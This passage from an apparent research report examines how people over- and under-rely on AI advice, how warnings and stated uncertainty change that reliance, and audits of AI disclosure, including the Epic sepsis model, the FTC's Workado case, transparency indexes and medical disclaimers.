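An accuracy figure would not reveal every limitation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied recommendations that favoured job applicants of one race. It analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, again recruited through Prolific. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose and to catch participants who were not reading. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore picked two people from one group and one from the other.

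The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Some were neutral, some were as biased as three real language models had been on the same CVs, and some favoured one group every time. For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendation favoured the white candidates in 49% of cases. The figure was 75% when the AI favoured the white candidates in about 74% of cases, 90% when it always favoured them, and 9% when it always favoured the other group.

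Participants did not know about the bias. The researchers had told them that the study was about which AI tools behave most like human decision-makers and whether such tools save time, and explained its real purpose only afterwards. Because no group was told about the bias beforehand, the experiment shows how far an undisclosed bias can spread to a system's users, but it does not measure how much disclosure would reduce that spread.

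In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants said the recommendations had not been important to them. Among these participants, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favoring white men for well-paid jobs, changed decisions by only about 4%, while equally extreme bias in the other direction changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the stereotypical bias because it was more obvious to them, and cite earlier work in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. A warning about the direction of a system's bias might therefore help, particularly when people would not guess it. The figures also show that people can misjudge whether a system has influenced them.

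The 90% figure comes from choices among four equally good candidates, where no choice in a single round is wrong and a recommendation is a convenient way to break the tie. People would probably resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. But real shortlists do contain near-ties, and repeated small pushes in the same direction can exclude a whole group without any one decision looking unreasonable.

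The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. The evidence for this is thin, because although the effect of task order differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs, none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant.

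### People who rely on AI too little

There is plenty of evidence that people, including professionals, ignore good advice, and one could argue that this is a more common problem than over-trust. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about two experiments with systems that gave the probability of something being true. Moehring and colleagues compared people's behaviour against Bayesian updating, which means giving each piece of evidence the weight its reliability deserves.

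In one experiment, people checked factual statements with an AI's help. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%. This was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. In the other experiment, more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but on average its help did not make them more accurate. This was mainly because they acted as if the AI were less accurate than it is, which Moehring calls AI neglect. They judged their own accuracy correctly.

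Yet the radiologists' assessments did move towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that nothing was wrong, but when it was uncertain they did worse than with no help. Moehring attributes this partly to radiologists not noticing that the AI's assessment was based on the same image as their own. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an illness before the scan is read, and a faint shadow leads the radiologist and the AI each to put it at 70%. Two independent findings of that strength would together justify about 84%, but if both rest entirely on the same shadow, the probability is still 70%.

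A manager can make this mistake with a fraud flag. If he checks the night worker's flag against the badge file that the software read, he will find the same two hours and feel surer, although he has learned nothing new. He would need to open the next day's file to learn more.

Reluctance to accuse people can produce underuse too. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study in which people distrusted an AI lie detector more the higher the certainty it gave that someone was lying, and their distrust made its help less accurate. This is a failure if accuracy is the only measure. The judges in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment also "underused" their algorithm. Following it would have raised their accuracy from 56% to 67%, but they would have accused about twice as many honest writers. Whether their caution was a mistake depends on how bad it is to accuse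 an honest person compared with missing a lie, and an accuracy score weights the two errors equally.

Underuse and overreliance can also occur in the same experiment. The game-show participants who did not know their adviser's accuracy switched for 22% to 25% of transcripts, which was too often with the 20% adviser and not often enough with the 60% one. An average across many systems could therefore suggest that people are too sceptical, even while users of a bad system rely on it too much. The findings on neglect are evidence against the claim that people generally defer to machines, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people can't adjust to faults they don't know about.

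### From online participants to managers and officials

Most participants in these experiments worked at home for a few dollars. The $3 or 50 pence at stake was less than even the least serious error at their jobs would cost, and Wilson and colleagues paid a flat $8.65 whatever the participant chose. Some participants were inattentive. In 15% of the hiring rounds, participants selected the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded those rounds.

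These experiments don't establish how large the effects would be in workplaces. The 60% that people expected of the game-show AI was specific to that task and time, and a manager may expect much more from a product his employer has paid for. The five-point loss depends on how well people spotted liars from a transcript, which has little to do with judging timesheets.

The finding that reliance stays the same when quality is hidden should be more likely to hold outside the experiments, since it doesn't depend on carelessness. However, an official with a lot at stake might look for her own evidence, whereas the participants had no records to check and nobody to call. The experiments may therefore overstate overreliance in workplaces where checking is easy and staff have time for it, but understate it where staff are short of time or fear blame for overruling the system.

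It is unclear whether experience protects people from over-trusting a system. In the hiring study, participants who had hired or managed people followed the biased recommendations about as much as the others did, but this result was exploratory and many of them had only a little experience. The radiologists, who had long practice in reading X-rays, tended to give the AI's advice too little weight. They could also see the X-ray for themselves, whereas a manager reviewing a fraud flag often has only the flag and the worker's denial, and may have no reliable judgement of his own to compare with the system's.

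An experiment combining two of these designs would most closely resemble a dismissal or a refused benefit claim. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* varied what people knew about the system, but only their own money was at risk. Von Schenk and colleagues put a stranger's pay at risk but did not tell any of the judges the error rate. Telling only some judges that the algorithm misclassifies 47% of honest statements as lies would show whether disclosure protects the person accused.

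## Experiments with warnings and stated uncertainty

Besides giving an accuracy figure, a developer or deployer can warn people that a system makes mistakes, tell them which cases it gets wrong, or have it mark particular answers as uncertain. Researchers have tested all of these, and much of the variation in their results seems to depend on whether people have another way to find the right answer.

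### Warnings that a system can be wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a robot that introduced itself as fallible advised a total of 558 people. Its advice was in fact random. In one experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. In the other, 423 people worked online with virtual robots, some of which looked nothing like a person.

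Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

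| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants were right less than half the time. According to *Study* (2024), UC Merced's news report on the work, about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. However, the measured figure is the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer, so it does not show how many people did so.

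The experiments cannot show whether warnings work, because every participant heard the robot's warning and there was no unwarned group for comparison. The warning also gave them little information, since even an adviser that is right 95% of the time can err. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believes the robot is better at the task should usually follow it, and a warning that it can err doesn't change that for people who know they can err too. Participants who changed their answers had also been less sure of them, at about 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who kept theirs, at about 66.

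Participants were less willing to abandon an "ally" answer than an "enemy" one when the robot disagreed, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared warned and unwarned groups. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled each of the 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of one type, in which 60% of the cells were dark. In an experiment with 198 people, half read beforehand that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The warned half misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI had mislabelled, compared with about 30% for the unwarned half.

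The effect largely disappeared when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people. Warned participants got 32% of the affected samples wrong and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that was not significant. A third group, who worked without the AI, got only 4% wrong. Simply pooling the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without. A general warning may therefore help somewhat, but in the repeat experiment warned participants still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked without the AI.

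Everyone then classified more samples without the AI. The warned group got 15% of the affected type wrong, the unwarned group 24%, and the group that had never had the AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to carry the AI's mistake into their own later decisions. The evidence for this is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had the AI.

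The drone and tissue experiments differ most in whether participants could check the system's answer. The tissue sample stayed on the screen, and people could judge it accurately by looking. The drone operators could no longer see their photographs, so anyone who distrusted the robot had to rely on a shaky memory. The AI was also right on 83% of the tissue samples and made errors on only one type, whereas the robot's errors followed no learnable pattern. The robot's talk and gestures seem to matter less, because people still changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with a version that communicated only through a text box.

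A manager who can open the door records is in a similar position to the people who had the tissue sample in front of them. Without those records, he is closer to the drone operator, and a general warning may make him uneasy without changing what he does.

Vicente and Matute also tested two ways of stating the same error rate on 175 students. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the affected samples. The figure was 20% among those who read that 80% were correct and 29% among those who read neither statement. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the errors, but results for the two wordings did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

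The students who read neither figure followed the AI's wrong advice the most, although they later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. At least by the end, they knew roughly how often it erred, but this had not led them to reject its advice on the samples where it was wrong.

### Saying where a system fails

For the warehouse manager, a warning that the software is "wrong on night shifts" is more useful than one that it "may make mistakes". Half of the software's 100 monthly flags were wrong, including 40 of the 42 against night workers. If the manager has time to check 42 flags and knows only that the software makes mistakes, he has to pick them at random and will find about 21 wrong ones. If he knows about the night shifts, he can check those flags instead and find 40. He can also keep using the day-shift flags, whereas the general warning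 gives him the same reason to doubt every flag.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this kind of disclosure on 225 people. Participants classified hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive, satellite images by type of landscape, or photographs of birds by species. Some worked alone, some worked with a simulated AI, and others worked with the same AI and also saw a note on the cases it handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone with the AI was told it was 90% accurate. Over the 30 cases, it was actually right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another.

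The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. On these birds, people who saw the AI's answers without the note did worse than people who had no AI, and the note removed that loss. The notes made no significant difference on the other five groups where the AI was weak. Overall, people with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, but they did not significantly outperform people who had the AI without the notes in any task. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

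Even a specific note can be hard to use, as the hotel review task showed. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right one time in five. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who always reversed the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right four times in five. Participants did not benefit in this way, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this was because participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. In the woodpecker task, by contrast, people could look at the bird again and see the answer for themselves.

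Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be actionable, simple and limited to failures that are common or serious. An instruction to check the next day's file meets all three conditions, but stating only that 95% of night-shift flags are wrong leaves the manager to work out what to do.

A developer who can describe a fault this precisely may still have trouble fixing it. Cabrera and colleagues explain that fixing one failure in a machine-learning model often causes others, and that the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. This would be a poor excuse for the warehouse vendor, whose fault is an ordinary programming error, but a note would still protect night workers until the vendor fixed it.

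A system can also disclose which parts of a single output are weak. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment in which people researched cars with a language model. Highlighting the words the model had given low probability more than doubled people's accuracy, especially where the model had made a mistake. The same kind of highlighting did not help programmers completing code, apparently because the model's uncertainty about its next word was a poor guide to what they needed to change. When the highlighting instead marked the parts that probably needed editing, programmers finished faster and their code did better in tests.

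### When the system's answer contains its own doubt

A language model can signal doubt about a single answer by wording it cautiously. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
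| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly respond to such phrases, sometimes in ways a developer would not predict. Few writers would intend a large difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of phrases with similar percentages is uncertain.

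Stated doubt improves decisions only if it turns people away from wrong answers more than from right ones. One experiment that Passi and colleagues review tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Some had no AI, while the others saw answers from an AI search assistant that was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two of the groups with AI, half of the answers opened with doubt, phrased in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's unclear, but"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

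People without the AI got about 74% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw its answers without any stated doubt. First-person doubt raised accuracy to 73%, roughly the level without the AI. Impersonal doubt raised it to 68%, which was not a significant gain. The AI seems to have lowered accuracy by replacing people's own research. People without it used their own internet search for about 93% of answers, compared with 19% for those who saw its answers without stated doubt. Within the first-person group, people searched for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not, so the doubt helped partly by sending some people to look elsewhere.

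Expressing doubt should work better if a system does so for the answers most likely to be wrong. The probabilities a language model assigns to the possible answers are a rough guide to whether its choice is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how much of this information reaches users. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

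One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For GPT-3.5, the model's own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% of the time, but the participants' estimates were higher only 59% of the time. The results for the other two models were similar. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were right that their explanations failed to convey.

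Their other measure, calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. If people are 90% sure of ten answers and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The average gap across all groups, weighted by group size, was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

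Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer when the explanation expressed doubt, but more confident when it was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A manager may likewise trust a fraud flag more when it comes with a page of reasons, even if the reasons are poor.

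Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by analysing only the responses where the two already matched. For these responses, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so, like the drone operators, they could doubt the advice but had no better alternative. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of the questions, while the model's answer would have been right on 39% of them.

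The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are several generations old. Newer models may convey their uncertainty better or worse, so the size of the gap could well differ today. The tendency to take length as a sign of accuracy probably depends less on the model, since it concerns how people read.

In a 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's uncertainty helps more than explaining its verdict. They asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some participants saw only how certain the AI was, as a percentage. Others also saw reasons for its verdict, or reasons for its certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between two documents. Everyone could open the documents.

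Participants in every group named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was correct or certain. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation to read, so even an honest explanation of the AI's uncertainty may partly replace checking. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the people with the most misplaced trust will be the least likely to look at the evidence that would correct it.

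Access to evidence may matter even when people make little use of it. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* identified sources, supporting explanations and inconsistencies within explanations as features that affect how much people rely on an answer. Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, although they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that those sources were accurate. Outside a laboratory, a link that looks respectable could make a wrong answer seem just as credible if nobody opens it.

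### How disclosure can backfire

Expressions of doubt can lead people to reject good advice. In the medical experiment, impersonal doubt reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 67% to 52%, but it also reduced the share of right answers they followed from 95% to 83%. If a share w of the answers given with doubt is wrong, people gain about 15w percentage points of accuracy by rejecting wrong answers and lose about 12(1 − w) by rejecting right ones, so their accuracy improves overall only if w is above roughly 43%. First-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers by 8 points and on right answers by 3, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 26%.

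These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They explain why expressing doubt about randomly chosen answers could help in an experiment where half the answers were wrong. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same random doubt would make people less accurate, so the developer of a good system has to concentrate doubt on the answers most likely to be wrong. The thresholds also count accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, so doubt can be worthwhile well below them when a wrong flag gets a worker fired.

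A warning that appears on every output also does not help people decide which outputs to trust, and people who see it all day may stop reading it. Cabrera and colleagues cite this "alert fatigue" as their reason for limiting notes to the failures that matter most. Vicente and Matute showed participants their warning only once, at the start. In the repeat experiment, the warned group made more errors on the affected samples in the second half of the AI-assisted work than in the first. They may have forgotten the warning, but the unwarned group's errors increased too, so people may simply have grown used to following the AI. The whole task took about 13 minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a warning that a benefits officer sees every day for a year.

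A specific note carries a different risk, because people may assume that whatever it doesn't mention is sound. Cabrera and colleagues found some sign that people who saw notes on the weak groups relied more on the AI elsewhere, though not significantly more than people who had the AI without notes. Relying on it more would have been sensible in their experiment, since the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary cases. In the warehouse, about one day-shift flag in six is wrong, and a manager warned only about night shifts might stop checking day-shift flags. A note that also gave the day-shift error rate would reduce this risk.

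Some of the deception-detection experiments found that accuracy figures can raise reliance, and explanations can do the same. Passi and colleagues report that people find explanations convincing even when these contain contradictions and made-up claims. They also describe an experiment in which people saw background information alongside an AI's answer. If a model names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, for example, it helps to know that Cash was American. The background information reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%, but when it was false, it made people more confident in their own judgement.

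Correcting an answer may reduce over-trust more than explaining it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, report that corrections reduced estimated over-trust in a chatbot in all six cases they observed, but those cases came from only 15 sessions.

### The types of disclosure compared

The tasks differ too much to compare effect sizes across rows. Where a cell gives two percentages, the first is the share of such advice that people followed without the disclosure, and the second is the share they followed with it.

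| Disclosure | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on following right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot describes itself as fallible (Holbrook and colleagues) | Unknown, as nobody went unwarned | Unknown |
| General written warning (Vicente and Matute) | 30% to 17% in one experiment; 35% to 32%, not significant, in the repeat | No clear change |
| "20% of recommendations are wrong" (Vicente and Matute) | 29% to 13%, significant only in the later samples | No clear change |
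| "80% of recommendations are correct" (Vicente and Matute) | 29% to 20%, not significant | No clear change |
| Note on the cases where the AI does badly (Cabrera and colleagues) | Fell for one of six weak groups; no significant change for the others | Possibly a slight rise |
| First-person doubt, medical questions | 56% to 48% | 92% to 89% |
| Impersonal doubt, medical questions | 67% to 52% | 95% to 83% |
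| Doubt matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | People spotted likely errors better, but their answers did not improve | Not measured separately |
| Longer explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | Not measured, but confidence in the answers rose | Not measured, but confidence in the answers rose |

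## Audits of what developers and models disclose

The researchers who ran these experiments had usually chosen the system's errors, so they knew how often it was wrong. Outside the laboratory, someone has to measure a product's errors before anyone can disclose them. For the Epic sepsis model and the Workado text detector, both the seller's figure and a less favorable measurement are public.

### The Epic sepsis model

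Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured only 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. The table is calculated from their counts.

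| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. The absence of an alert also did little to rule out sepsis, since 5.4% of patients without one had it, compared with 6.6% of all patients. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. It flagged 183 who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

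Singh explained the gap between the two AUC figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict the cases doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, when an alert comes too late to help. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under its own definition, but considered that definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

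The Michigan result does not hold everywhere either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model have found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results supported Epic's figures, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But a nurse cannot tell from an AUC how often an alert is right. The table shows the results when each site's alert threshold is set to catch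 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Even at the best site, about three in four alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The threshold also varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's.

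The last column counts patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before staff had a blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients, and Wong and colleagues left them out. If they count as missed, the Michigan model caught about 42% of sepsis cases instead of 60%. Epic's advice is useful disclosure because it identifies the patients whose scores staff should ignore, but the AUC does not account for these patients.

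Hospitals that switched on the first version without testing it had little information about its accuracy beyond Epic's figures. Wong and colleagues say sepsis tools are commonly adopted this way. Doctors and nurses at these hospitals had to decide how much weight to give an alert, or the lack of one. Patients are treated late when the model misses a case, and they get less attention when staff are busy with false alarms. Neither study recorded how much clinicians trusted the model.

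Healthcare organisations kept using the first version after its limitations were published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 were still using it, and 95 were using the second version.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold an "AI Content Detector" that marked each sentence of a text as likely or unlikely to be AI-generated. Workado claimed 98% accuracy in some parts of its website and 98.3% in others, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

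The FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado neither built the model underlying its product nor tested the product on the kind of text its customers submitted. The model came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the product mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, including text from AI models that the students had not used in training.

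The students had tested their model on both academic and non-academic text and published the results. Workado advertised the academic result, 98%. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated material. Anyone who found the students' results could have seen this limitation, but the advertised figure didn't show it.

The FTC announced the 53% figure as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and compared the product to a coin toss, but in the complaint it is the share of AI-generated text that the model correctly identified. If the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both of the students' figures come from that test, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written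 texts, compared with half for a coin toss.

That could still do a lot of harm. If a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated, the tool would at these rates flag 53 of the 100 and about 38 honest essays, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong. The teacher could not work this out from either the advertised 98% or the FTC's 53%.

Workado sold mainly to marketers, students and other writers, who paid up to $49 a month and often wanted to know whether their own text would read as AI-generated. A customer who relied on a wrong "human" result might submit the text and have it flagged by someone else's detector. When a teacher or editor relies on such a tool, a false positive harms the writer. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating and journalists whose articles are rejected, but does not identify anyone harmed by Workado's product.

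The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that Workado must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and that the order lasts 20 years with some exceptions. The provisions it describes do not require Workado to pay anything, but later violations can bring civil penalties. Because Workado settled the case, no court tested the allegations.

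The order stops Workado from overstating the detector's accuracy but does not require it to disclose the detector's error rate. If Workado makes no claim about accuracy, it does not have to post any evidence, and a teacher who uses the tool may know no more about its limits than before.

### What developers publish about their models

The Epic and Workado cases drew attention because someone suspected a problem, so they are not evidence of how common such gaps are. Broader audits check what many developers disclose, but they rarely test whether the disclosures are true.

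Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models on which other firms build products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in scoring, because the researchers added 55 criteria, revised 36 others and made some stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

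Earlier editions of the index scored limitations separately, but the 2025 edition combines them with risks and trustworthiness, so it cannot show whether disclosure of limitations alone got better or worse. It does show that companies are much more willing to publish what their models can do than what might go wrong.

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 |
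| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence on whether the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the capability tests | 0 |

The last row affects how much anyone can trust the first. A model that saw the test questions during training may score well on them and do worse on new ones, so a buyer who doesn't know how many of the questions were in the training data cannot tell how much of a high score will carry over to real work.

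The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may ask for more information, or the companies may put more effort into disclosure. IBM scored 95, so it is possible to disclose most of what the index covers. The lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14.

A deployer usually buys a finished product, which may have less safety documentation than the model inside it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision), 13 of which were for automating business tasks. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four came with safety evaluations of the agent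 itself. Some developers may share test results privately with customers, which the index would not record.

### Model cards and who sees them

A model card describes one model, while a system card describes a deployed system, which may combine several models with safeguards around them. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that they covered some or all of 11 topics: the model's architecture, computing needs, test metrics, licence, intended uses, out-of-scope uses, training data, limitations, bias, safety tests and interpretability (how well people can understand how it works).

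More than 90% of the 100 cards covered architecture, test metrics and computing needs. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an earlier study of 32,111 cards, found that limitations and evaluation were among the sections developers filled in least often. Most of the 100 later cards did cover evaluation, but the two studies sampled and scored cards differently, so this is weak evidence that cards have improved.

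Mamirov and colleagues also used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Each model could earn up to four points for information on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and together the models lost 124 of the 200 points available. The scores depend heavily on what the scorers value. xAI scored about 80%, one of the best results, but the transparency index published the same month ranked it joint last. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety topics the most weight, whereas about a third of the index concerns training data, computing power and other inputs.

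Even a complete card may never reach the decision-maker. Suppose the warehouse vendor adds a language model that writes a short explanation of each fraud flag. The model's developer publishes a card on its website, and the vendor's engineers read it when choosing the model. The warehouse's buyers see a contract and a sales presentation, and the manager sees only the flag and its explanation. Unless the vendor passes on the model's limitations, nobody at the warehouse learns about them. Mamirov and colleagues similarly say that hospitals, schools and public agencies lack visibility into the risks and version changes of the models they use.

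Even if the manager found the card, he would probably have trouble using it. The 100 cards on Hugging Face used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. The card also wouldn't mention the midnight fault, because that fault is in the vendor's own code. Only someone who has tested the finished product can report its limitations.

### Disclaimers and doubt in the models' answers

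Chatbot users do not need to find a model card if the answer itself includes a warning. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted medical disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025. They gave language models 500 medical questions, and models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Each model received every item three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting that the user see a doctor did not count.

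| Models from | Answers to questions with a disclaimer | Image answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% (one model) | Not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | No single figure reported |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The decline for medical questions is clear, although the starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure of 1.05% for images is doubtful. Sharma and colleagues report that the 2025 models of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic gave almost no disclaimers on images, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 27% of mammograms, 69% of X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. That would still be a fall from 19.6%, but the fall would depend on which company's model a patient used.

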